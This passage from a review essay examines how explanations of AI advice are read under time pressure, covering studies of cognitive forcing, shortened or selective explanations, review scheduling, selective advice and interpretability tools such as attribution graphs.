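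These thresholds are approximate, and people might reject good advice less often if they knew the AI was more accurate. The thresholds also apply only if all errors are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the 21% threshold falls to below 3%. The objection is therefore strong for an accurate AI in routine work, but much weaker where a missed error could kill someone.

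None of the experiments that favour forcing set a deadline, so the point about time is harder to answer. In the 2021 study, people took about 15 minutes to answer 26 questions, or roughly 35 seconds each, so a 30-second delay is nearly as long as people spent on a typical question. A doctor who waited 30 seconds for each of twenty patients would lose ten minutes. Swaroop and colleagues did use a timer, and found that answering first took longer, with only weak evidence that it offered protection. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, a financial penalty made people deliberate more, but they did not use advice better as a result.

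In the earlier example, a 2-minute check saves 1 minute on average, so forcing a reader to make it would leave her a minute worse off on average. Forcing makes sense when readers misjudge what a check is worth, or when someone else would suffer from the error. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. Repeated interruptions can also lose their effect. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies found that forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

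Buçinca and colleagues reply that designers can make people think first only in the few cases where this is likely to improve the decision. Suppose an AI is wrong in 15 of 100 cases and marks 20 cases as doubtful, of which 10 are wrong. Using the gains and losses from the 2021 study, a delay in every case would add 50 minutes and lead to about one fewer right answer than no delay. A delay in only the doubtful cases would add 10 minutes and lead to about one more right answer than no delay. In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues found that help adapted to the case and the person led to more accurate decisions than any fixed kind of help.

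The reply depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. In this example, the AI did not mark 5 of the 15 errors, and readers may check unmarked cases even less if they start to assume that an answer without a delay is safe.

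## Can explanations be made quicker to read without misleading?

A designer can give people less to read instead of making them spend longer on a case. COGAM did this by redrawing some of a model's curves as bars. Other designs leave the model unchanged and shorten only what the reader sees, by hiding detail until someone asks for it, showing a few chosen features, building the explanation up in steps, or replacing a chart with text or a picture. All of these save time by leaving something out, and the reader often can't tell whether the missing part mattered.

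### One refusal, shortened four ways

The invented lender described earlier approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 60%. One applicant's prediction starts from the average of 55%. Her income adds 18 points, her payment record adds 12 and her years in the job add 7. Her debts subtract 11, the loan size subtracts 9 and her age subtracts 13. The total is 59%, so the lender refuses her.

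With progressive disclosure, the loan officer sees only "59%, refuse" and a button that opens the six scores. If he assumes that the applicant's debts explain the refusal, he has no reason to press the button.

A selective explanation shows the features this reader would consider relevant, perhaps income, payment record and debts. Adding those three scores to the average gives 74%, which would mean approval. The display leaves out age, the feature an auditor would most want to see, even though the model would have approved her without the age score.

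An explanation might start with a rule that fits most applicants, such as "approve if income is above $40,000 and there are no missed payments", and then add the exceptions. A loan officer who stops reading after the rule would expect the model to approve an applicant who meets it, even if one of the exceptions means the model rejects her.

A sentence could also replace the chart: "Her income and payment record are strong, but her debts and the size of the loan count against her." This is true and sounds like a complete answer, but it leaves out age and how much each feature counted.

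### Detail on request

The best-known test of progressive disclosure, Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), used a web page that rated the mood of people's writing. The ratings came from a linear model that gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight, and they were off by about 16 points on average on a 100-point scale. One version of the page showed only a gauge with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word by its weight as people typed.

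The analysis covers 74 people. With each version, they wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience, with no time limit. Before trying the versions, they expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again, and they trusted the two about equally. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, but NASA-TLX workload ratings didn't differ between the versions.

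The reasons people gave for preferring the gauge are more worrying than the split. Nearly a quarter of them believed that it took the whole text into account, but both versions used the same model, which looked only at single words. The gauge was also easier to like partly because it hid mistakes by the model that the colours exposed. One participant lost confidence when the page marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant.

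Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students who thought aloud while using the page. Half saw the colours while typing, and the rest saw them only after they finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Some students wanted colours on only the few words that carried strong emotion. Four saw a conflict between the gauge and the words, for example when most of the coloured words were green but the gauge showed a negative mood. They had assumed that the rating was a simple count of positive and negative words. One of them looked again and worked out that "upset" outweighed several mildly positive words. That student understood the model better because the word-level detail contradicted a first guess that the gauge alone would not have corrected.

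Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from simple feedback at first, even though it hides possible errors. This may suit a mood meter, since people know how they felt and can judge the rating themselves, but a loan officer doesn't know whether an applicant will repay.

The students also pressed the button as part of the session, so the interviews don't show how many people would press it unprompted. In a later study, published in 2026, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues offered help on request, and people who don't enjoy effortful thinking seldom asked for it.

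### The features a reader would choose

People rarely give every cause when they explain something. Someone describing a motorway crash will mention a sudden lane change but probably not that the car was doing 75 miles an hour, like the cars around it. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to make software similarly selective. Their method first collects people's views on which features matter in a small sample of cases. A separate model then predicts which features of a new case the reader would consider relevant, and the display prioritises them.

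In two experiments, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They saw an AI's prediction and an explanation that highlighted words. In the first experiment, 118 people gave their own views, either by choosing any words they thought relevant or by criticising the AI's highlights. In the second, with 161 people, the views came from a panel of similar users.

Compared with ordinary highlights, selective ones improved people's decisions, reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong, and made people feel that they understood the model better. However, some of the benefit seemed to come from being able to give their own views rather than from the selection. The method was meant to reduce readers' effort, but giving those views raised the overall workload for some of them.

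These experiments are more informative than most tests of shorter explanations because they measured errors on cases where the advice was wrong. But the selected words matched the correct answer better than the unselected ones did, so the highlights may have helped partly by becoming better hints about the review. If so, they also became less faithful to the model. For example, if a model wrongly calls a review positive because of the word "is", a display that drops words people find irrelevant may help a reader reach the right answer but hide the cause of the mistake from a developer.

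Lai and colleagues recognise that people seldom explain themselves to help the listener find flaws in their reasoning, although someone deciding whether to accept advice needs that help. Their method can also select features by other standards, such as how unusual a feature is or whether someone could change it. An auditor could therefore ask for the features that nobody expected to matter. The danger is in using one selection for every reader, or hiding the other features so completely that nobody knows they exist.

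De Jong and colleagues found that partial explanations worked less well than complete ones. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because their partial explanations left out some of the AI's solution, not features that people considered irrelevant.

### One explanation at a time

Building up an explanation in steps spreads the same material over time. In theory, this lowers cognitive load because the reader has less to hold in mind at once. It also makes the order important, because a reader may anchor on the first step or stop there if it gives a good enough account.

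Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared the two arrangements in DashAI, free software for building models without programming. Half of the 20 participants were novices in machine learning and half were experts. Ten people generated and studied three explanations one at a time: a partial dependence plot, a feature importance ranking and SHAP scores for a single case. The other ten generated all three and studied them together.

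Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.38). The test compared every person in one group with every person in the other, making 100 pairs, and counted who gave the higher rating in each. If the arrangement made no difference, each group should have the higher rating in about 50 pairs. The actual split was 38 to 62. With groups this small, the split would have had to reach about 23 to 77 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference.

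At least 80% of Abarca and colleagues' participants completed each task, which meant generating and analysing an explanation. The completion rate was lowest for the SHAP scores. Abarca and colleagues do not report how long the tasks took or any test with misleading cases. Participants were also told to go through all three explanations, so they had little opportunity to stop after the first, which is the main risk of working in steps.

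### A picture in a fraction of a second

The usual explanation for an AI image classifier's prediction is a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the image that most influenced the prediction. The overlay doesn't show which features in those areas the model used. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a line drawing of those features.

To explain why an AI labels a face "surprised", the software works as follows:

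1. It predicts which facial movements are present, such as raised inner eyebrows or a dropped jaw.
2. It finds where in the photo each movement appears and how much it matters to the label.
3. It extracts fine lines from those areas and starts a drawing of 24 curved strokes.
4. It adjusts the strokes repeatedly to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(similarity to the photo's lines) − 0.1 × (similarity to the AI's label) + 0.01 × (curviness of the strokes).

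Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly people could read the result. They limited how long participants could look at each image, but not how long they could take to decide. Each of 176 online participants saw 72 images, each for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, with random lines shown before and after. They then chose which of six expressions the image conveyed and which facial movements they had noticed. A pilot study with 80 people tested times up to 500 milliseconds and found no significant differences from 167 milliseconds onwards.

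At 33 milliseconds, people recognised the AI's label significantly more often from the sketches than from the original photos, perhaps because a photo has too much detail to take in so quickly. Simple outlines of the face also worked better than photos at that speed. With more time, photos worked best. Saliency maps shown without the photo worked worst, and extra time didn't help people recognise the label from them. At every duration above 33 milliseconds, people recalled more facial movements from the sketches than from any of the other explanations.

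This is good evidence that a sketch can convey an AI's answer almost at a glance. But the researchers scored people on whether they named the AI's label, not on whether that label was correct. The model was about 82% accurate, and a sketch may convey its wrong answers as quickly as its right ones.

This could happen because one term in the formula pulls the drawing towards the AI's label. If the AI mistakes an angry face for a disgusted one, the strokes may come out looking slightly more disgusted, and the sketch would then seem to support the mistake to anyone who checks it. The effect may be small, because the label has a low weight and the software ignores it for the last 30% of the adjustments. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this effect, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether people could find the AI's errors.

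Their interviews include examples of misleading pictures. An outline made a surprised face look happy to one person. In a separate study of skin lesions with ten non-experts, the uneven grey mask on one display made someone think the lesion itself varied in colour, which is a warning sign of melanoma. Another kind of sketch cut a lesion in half and made it seem asymmetrical, which is also a warning sign. The drawing style caused all of these errors, and a reader who looked only at the drawing could not have discovered them.

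### Words beside the chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether chart descriptions written by a language model help people who don't build models. The 128 online participants looked at seven explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts, partial dependence plots and a heatmap of a circuit board. Everyone saw each explanation twice, once alone and once with a description by GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of two orders.

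| Sample | Median seconds on a page, chart alone | Median seconds, chart and text | Gain in perceived understanding (5-point scale) | Gain in perceived trust (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, 128 people, text by GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.4 | 22.7 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| October 2025, 63 people, text by GPT-4o | 21.4 | 41.1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The researchers measured perceived understanding by asking people how far they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works". Participants did not have to predict what the model would do, explain a chart or find a mistake. Practitioners can badly misjudge their own understanding. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists rated their understanding of the charts highly but noticed fewer than half of the planted problems.

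Text almost doubled page times in the smaller sample but barely changed them in the larger one. Truss and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they decline to treat page time as a measure of cognitive load. Page time included the time people spent entering their ratings, and people could switch to another browser tab.

Even so, the typical participant can't have read most of the description of the circuit-board heatmap. It runs to about 200 words, which would take roughly 50 seconds at an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute. In the main sample, the median time on that page was 15 seconds, including the time spent on ratings. Yet perceived understanding rose more for this heatmap than for any other explanation. Some people may have found the two sentences about the bright area on the board and sensibly skipped the rest. Others may have felt better informed just because there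 was an explanation.

The rise in trust also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers had told the language model to present the chart as an aid to decisions and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. So the circuit-board text ended with the statement that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether this board is faulty.

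A statistical analysis linked almost all of the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding. But people rated both their trust and their understanding on the same page, and the researchers did not vary understanding separately. The researchers accept that the text may have given people real insight or an illusion of it, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

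Describing a chart in text adds another source of error, because the chart may misrepresent the model and the text may then misrepresent the chart. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) go further in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They argue that when an AI recommends a change of dose, a nurse or doctor gains little from seeing that kidney function scored +0.15 and needs to know why the change makes clinical sense. Their design principles, based on theory and interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, favour a plausible explanation in context over full detail of the algorithm "where appropriate".

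A language model can often give a plausible reason for wrong advice. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, ChatGPT wrote a fluent case for whichever label the AI had chosen. In Spillner and colleagues' study, text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how to keep such explanations faithful, and who is responsible when a clear but imperfect one informs a serious decision.

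### When an easy display ends the search

| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Errors on misleading cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Whittaker | Overall rating with or without coloured words | Perceived accuracy, trust, preference, workload | No |
| Lai and colleagues | Selected or ordinary highlights | Decisions, reliance, perceived understanding, workload | Yes, when the AI was wrong |
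| Abarca and colleagues | Explanations one at a time or together | Task completion, satisfaction, trust | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sketches, outlines, saliency maps and photos | Recognition of the AI's label and recall of cues after brief viewing | No |
| Truss and colleagues | Charts with or without text | Perceived understanding, perceived trust, page time | No |

The cost-benefit account shows why speed and satisfaction can't replace that last column. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and each missed error wastes 10 minutes. Suppose a designer shortens the explanation so that it takes 15 seconds to read. If readers still catch a fifth of the errors, it saves them 24 seconds on average, which is more than the time they spend reading it. If the designer has cut the part where most errors would show, and readers catch only 5%, it saves them just 6 seconds, which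 is less than the reading time. Both versions are equally quick to read, and people might like them equally well.

A pleasant display can also discourage people from looking any further. The 30-second check that catches 90% of errors saves 108 seconds on average. Suppose a reader sees a clear paragraph above it and comes to believe that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time. She now expects the check to save 27 seconds, less than the 30 it takes, so she skips it. The check would still save 108 seconds on average, because neither its accuracy nor the AI's has changed.

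Zhang and colleagues present sketches as a way to accommodate people's tendency to satisfice. That works if the first impression is right, or if the display includes a warning when it may not be. It is still unclear how often easy displays lead people to stop searching early. Usability and satisficing were only weakly correlated in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 data, and which caused which can't be determined from those correlations.

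A direct test would give one group a short explanation with the full version behind a button, and another group the full version from the start. In some test cases, the AI's error would be visible only in the part the short version leaves out. The researchers could count how many people opened the full version and how many errors each group caught.

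## How can work be arranged so that explanations get read when they matter?

Putting a full explanation behind a button helps little unless people press the button when the AI is wrong. An organisation can let each reader decide when to open the explanation, or it can decide in advance which cases get more time, which get an explanation and which get no AI advice.

### When people at work want an explanation

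In Hong and colleagues' 2020 interviews, much of the reading people described took place before anyone used the model on a real case. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "white paper" together, explaining what each feature means and why using it carries no legal risk. While testing a model, builders check cases for which they know how it should behave, and look for odd ones where it might fail. One consultant found that the top of a feature importance chart usually held "rather banal things", and that anything new tended to appear around the fifth or sixth feature, where a reader who stops at the top would miss it.

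Once a model is in use, people ask for explanations mainly when the stakes are high, when they disagree with the model, or when they have to justify its decision to someone such as a bank's client. Disagreement is an easy way to spot cases that need a closer look. But a person who reads explanations only when she disagrees with the AI won't check the mistakes they both make.

An organisation can establish in advance how reliable a model is in general, as the clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' 2021 study of time-constrained medical decisions wanted. But a doctor can't tell from clinical validation whether the model is wrong about the patient in front of her.

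In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about when they would want an explanation for a particular patient (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). The interviews used a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient gets worse and lists three main factors behind each warning. The clinicians wanted explanations for complicated patients and unfamiliar situations, but saw little need for them in routine matters such as allocating beds. Seven of the 14 asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen its alerts prove accurate.

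These are opinions about a prototype, and every alert in the scenarios was correct. That weakens one of the more surprising findings, that clinicians didn't mind when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. On a real shift, they wouldn't yet know whether the alert was accurate, and an odd explanation might be their only hint that it was wrong.

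People who build models may need a different kind of support. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) describes a study of 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company, and a follow-up in which seven practitioners reacted to early design ideas. The researchers concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching about interpretability methods during their ordinary work. This is also a recommendation, not a measured benefit. It is consistent with what Naqvi and colleagues observed in 2026: experts stopped consulting charts once they felt they knew enough.

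*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that AI information and recommendations improved experts' decisions about life-saving interventions, even though some recommendations were wrong. But it is hard to decide when a recommendation should appear in an emergency, because what the team knows about the patient keeps changing. An early recommendation may rest on too little information, but the team may already have acted by the time a later one appears.

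### Ten cases in ten minutes

People who can't get more time can still choose where to spend it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor has ten minutes in total to review an AI's advice on ten patients. The AI marks two cases as doubtful. Its advice has a 50% chance of being wrong in each of those two and a 5% chance in each of the other eight, so the ten cases contain 1.4 errors on average. The doctor catches 20% of the errors in cases she reviews for half a minute, 40% in those she reviews for one minute and 80% in those she reviews for three.

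If she gives every case one minute, she catches 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 errors on average. If she gives the doubtful cases three minutes each and the others half a minute each, she still finishes in ten minutes, and she catches

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 errors.

This gain depends on the AI being unsure about the cases it gets wrong. In the table, the total stays at 1.4 errors and only their location changes.

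| Where most of the likely errors are | Caught with equal time | Caught with more time for marked cases |
|---|---|---|
| In the two cases the AI marked as doubtful | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Spread evenly over all ten cases | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| In two cases the AI was confident about | 0.56 | 0.34 |

With these numbers, the weighted schedule is better only if the two marked cases contain more than a third of the expected errors. The doctor also has to catch enough additional errors in the extra minutes. If the doctor could catch 45% of errors in half a minute and 70% in one, but still only 80% in three, the two schedules would do equally well even if the errors were distributed as the AI predicted.

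### More time for doubtful cases

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a schedule of this kind with real time limits. Participants predicted whether students would pass a class. For each student, they saw ten facts and the AI's prediction, but not how the AI had reached it. They first practised on 15 students, for whom the AI was right about 85% of the time, so they had reason to trust it.

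The first experiment tested whether more time weakens anchoring. Forty-seven people each judged 36 students, nine at each of four time limits (10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds), and could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so people who had learned the task had good reason to disagree. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25. The fitted trend rose about 15 percentage points over the extra 15 seconds, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 27 points.

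The researchers interpret the rise as weaker anchoring. But people with only 10 seconds and no AI would probably also have misjudged more students, and the experiment had no such group for comparison.

In the second experiment, 479 people judged 40 students. The AI was unsure about half of them and confident about the rest. It used only seven of the ten facts, so people could sometimes correct it. One group had 17.5 seconds for every student, and another had 10 or 25 seconds at random. Two groups had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. One of these also saw the study's only "explanation", a label giving the AI's confidence as low or high.

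| Group | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The schedule alone made almost no difference. People who also saw the label corrected more of the errors the AI made when it was unsure, but they still did far worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI. The wrong answer on the screen still influenced them despite the extra time. No group saw the label without the schedule, so the label alone may have produced the improvement.

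Overall accuracy barely changed, partly because the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether it was right. It misjudged half of the students it was unsure of and 30% of those it was confident about, so 6 of its 16 errors were in the confident cases, where people had the least time. People without AI got only 29.8% of those 6 right, so a few more seconds would probably have corrected few of the errors. Where people know better than a confident AI, a short time limit would prevent the check that could have caught its error.

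Unexpectedly, people given the schedule without the label agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group, even though they had less time to find fault with them. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending the most time on the AI's weakest predictions made people distrust it overall. They proved that their schedule is the best possible only under the assumption that more time never improves decisions when the AI is confident.

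Later experiments only partly support a link between time and reliance. In 2024, Swaroop and colleagues found that a timer clearly raised over-reliance when advice came first, but in 2026 Rosbach and colleagues found no increase in overturned judgements under a countdown.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Another way to direct people's attention is to withhold advice when they would do as well without it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people always saw an algorithm's advice after giving their own estimate. In 66% of cases, the person's first estimate was already at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

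They then ran an experiment with 1,096 online participants, who saw advice but no explanations. Each participant estimated how likely 50 real defendants were to break the conditions of their release before trial. After each estimate, software decided whether to show the algorithm's estimate, and if it did, the participant could revise. The software had learned from 6,250 earlier predictions, labelled by whether the algorithm or the person had come closer to what the defendant really did. Noti and Chen scored each final estimate as

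1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the conditions and 0 if not.

| When the advice appeared | Average score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the software expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin, although people saw it in only 37% of cases. They also followed it much more readily than constant advice. Among people who received advice at random, those who got less of it followed it more. Swaroop and colleagues later found the same scarcity effect when people had no timer. Scarce advice could therefore do more harm when it is wrong.

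Constant advice had a less obvious drawback. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of cases and were unusually accurate when they did. People who received selective advice continued to choose zero.

About a third of the defendants broke their conditions, so someone who answered "30%" every time would also score about 0.78, which makes these scores less impressive. With selective advice, people gave a high-risk rating to 23% of the defendants who kept their conditions, against 38% with constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who broke them, against 42%. Which kind of advice is better depends on whether false alarms or missed violations do more harm.

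This method saves someone in a hurry only the time a second look would take. She still has to make her own estimate in every case, because the software uses it to determine whether she needs advice.

*TeamRules*, an algorithm described in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), also predicts whether the person will accept its advice. It gives advice as a readable rule, and only when a rule covers the case and the person has at least a 50% chance of accepting it. In training, it balances the human-AI team's errors against the number of times the advice contradicts the person. Withholding other advice could spare people advice they would ignore. But a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis is also unlikely to accept advice, so the algorithm might not warn her when she most needs it.

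### Choosing the kind of help

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had software select one of four kinds of help for each decision, including an explanation without a recommendation and help on request. Their 2026 paper reports the same experiments, which were on prescribing exercise.

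The software learned as follows:

1. The researchers had people do the task with kinds of help chosen at random.
2. They recorded the situation in each case, including the AI's uncertainty and the person's Need for Cognition, along with the help given and the result.
3. From these records, the software estimated the value of each kind of help in each situation:

   value = expected reward in this case + expected value of the best choices in later cases.

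4. For each new decision, it picked the kind of help with the highest value.

The second term in the formula accounts for the delayed effects that help can have. An explanation without an answer may lower accuracy now but still be worthwhile if it teaches the person something useful for later cases. The researchers could reward correct decisions, later test scores or both.

Software trained for accuracy improved decisions in both experiments, whether or not people enjoyed effortful thinking (a trait called Need for Cognition). Software trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy version did only in the first experiment, and only among those low in Need for Cognition. Buçinca and colleagues think one reason for this weaker result is that no available kind of help reliably teaches people.

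This is better evidence for adapting explanations than Noti and Chen's experiment, which varied only advice. But the rewards did not include time, so they did not favor quick explanations over slow ones. A hospital could reduce the reward slightly for every second a decision takes, though someone would have to decide how many seconds a correct answer is worth. Rahman and colleagues recommend optional explanations, but the finding that people low in Need for Cognition seldom request help is a reason to be cautious about them.

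### Does one setting suit everyone?

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found large differences within a small group. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation matched parts of each image to similar parts of images from the AI's training data.

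The AI's estimate cut participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation brought it to 14.3, a difference that could be due to chance. But six people improved with the explanation, three of them by about 6 or 7 days, and four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days. One of those two wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Another participant, whose error hardly changed, thought proof of the AI's accuracy was enough of an explanation.

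Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but people who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to have improved (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). However, Nagendran and colleagues found no link between usefulness ratings and influence in 2023, so a trial period followed by a questionnaire is a plausible but unproven way to choose a setting. Practice may also account for some of the changes in the 2025 study, because everyone saw the explanations last and nobody repeated the task without them.

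If nothing predicts who benefits, software could adjust to people as they work. Swaroop and colleagues proposed this in 2024 because each person's over-reliance stayed fairly stable, while personality questionnaires barely predicted it. A tool might switch a user to the answer-first order after she accepts several wrong recommendations, though their experiments did not test this.

Measuring over-reliance on the job would be slow. If an AI is wrong in one case out of five, 50 cases contain only about ten chances to over-rely. Someone who follows half of all wrong advice on average could easily follow anywhere from two to eight of those ten. Measurement also requires the right answers, which may arrive weeks later or never. Test cases with known answers would solve that problem but would take time to complete.

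Nicolson and colleagues suggest instead giving sonographers some training and a format closer to their usual reasoning. Sonographers normally work with measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. These changes might help most people in the same way and make personal settings less necessary, but the researchers haven't tested this either. They could test it by giving half of a new group the redesigned explanation and half the old one, then comparing how widely the changes in error vary within each half.

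## Do the same limits apply to tools that look inside language models?

Researchers who look inside a language model have to work out what the parts of an explanation stand for, mostly from examples, before they can judge the explanation. A sonographer who looks at an explanation already knows what a fetal skull looks like, and a loan officer already knows what a missed payment is.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers in every layer. A single number rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers train a second, simpler network to rebuild the list from a larger set of parts, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers call these parts features too, but unlike age or fare in the Titanic data, they don't come with names, so someone has to name them.

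### Reading one feature

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a feature browser for a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which are active for each token. For any feature, the browser shows snippets of the articles that activate it most strongly.

For one feature, the top snippets mention the space shuttles Atlantis, Discovery and Enterprise. "Space Shuttle" is the obvious label, and a reader could stop there. But if she asks for snippets with weaker activations, she finds mentions of a space probe, Star Trek fans and an aircraft carrier called Enterprise, as well as a sentence that uses "shuttled" as a verb.

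The browser's error rates count every article in which the feature is active, however weakly. The error rate beside "Space Shuttle" may therefore come partly from articles that have nothing to do with spacecraft. Weak activations usually matter less, so she could dismiss these as noise and miss this effect.

She can also type in her own text to see whether it activates the feature. A snippet copied from an article may not activate it, because the activation can depend on parts of the article that the snippet leaves out. Even if the label passes this test, the feature may not affect the model's answer. The browser shows only a correlation between the two, so she would have to change the feature's activation and see whether the answer changes.

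Specialists also settle on wrong labels. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model adds numbers such as 36 and 59. From example texts, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could see the difference by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but most features can't be tested on every possible case. More texts of the same kind might have supported the same wrong label, so the mistake doesn't show that they stopped reading too early.

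### Reading one graph

An attribution graph shows how internal features led to one output. To draw it, the software replaces part of the model with a network of more readable features. It then connects the features that are active for a particular prompt, the text given to the model. The strength of each connection is

activation of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one.

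A full graph can have millions of connections, so the software keeps only the most influential parts. It converts each connection into a share of the receiving feature's input, multiplies the shares along every path and adds the results. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets half of its input from "Texas", and "Texas" gets 40% of its input from "Dallas". That path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on "say Austin". If "say Austin" also gets 10% of its input directly from "Dallas", the total influence of "Dallas" is 0.3.

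Ameisen and colleagues show how the cut-off affects one graph. The completeness score estimates the share of input to the important parts that the graph accounts for.

| Cut-off | Parts left to read | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's output was "Austin". To read the graph, they labelled each feature after looking at its example texts, and grouped similar features by hand. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin".

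The graph connects "Dallas" to "Austin" both through Texas and directly. The direct connections suggest that the model partly relies on a shortcut. The path through Texas looks like the way a person would work out the answer, so a reader could easily stop there and wrongly conclude that it is the only route.

The graph also describes the replacement network, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph by changing features in the original model. It named other state capitals when they suppressed the "Dallas" features, and answered "Sacramento" when they swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones. These results are good evidence for the middle step, but getting them took extra work after the graph already looked convincing.

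Some graphs omit the important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as the correct date. The choice depended on attention, which moves information between tokens, and the method doesn't explain attention. A reader would probably notice this gap because the account is plainly unfinished, but a missing step is harder to notice when the remaining steps make sense without it.

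### How long does a graph take?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one or two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this research for general readers, puts the time at "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of tens of words.

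These are the developers' impressions of their own work, not measurements of other people's. They also apply to cases where the method succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took an hour and a half, each satisfying explanation would take about six hours. The figure may be lower, since researchers can abandon an unpromising graph early.

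People outside the company can now make such graphs too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for drawing them and a public website for exploring them. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes time to master, so newcomers would probably need longer than the estimates suggest. Patel, Zhang and Hu's *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) repeats the 2025 figure of one to two hours without a new measurement.

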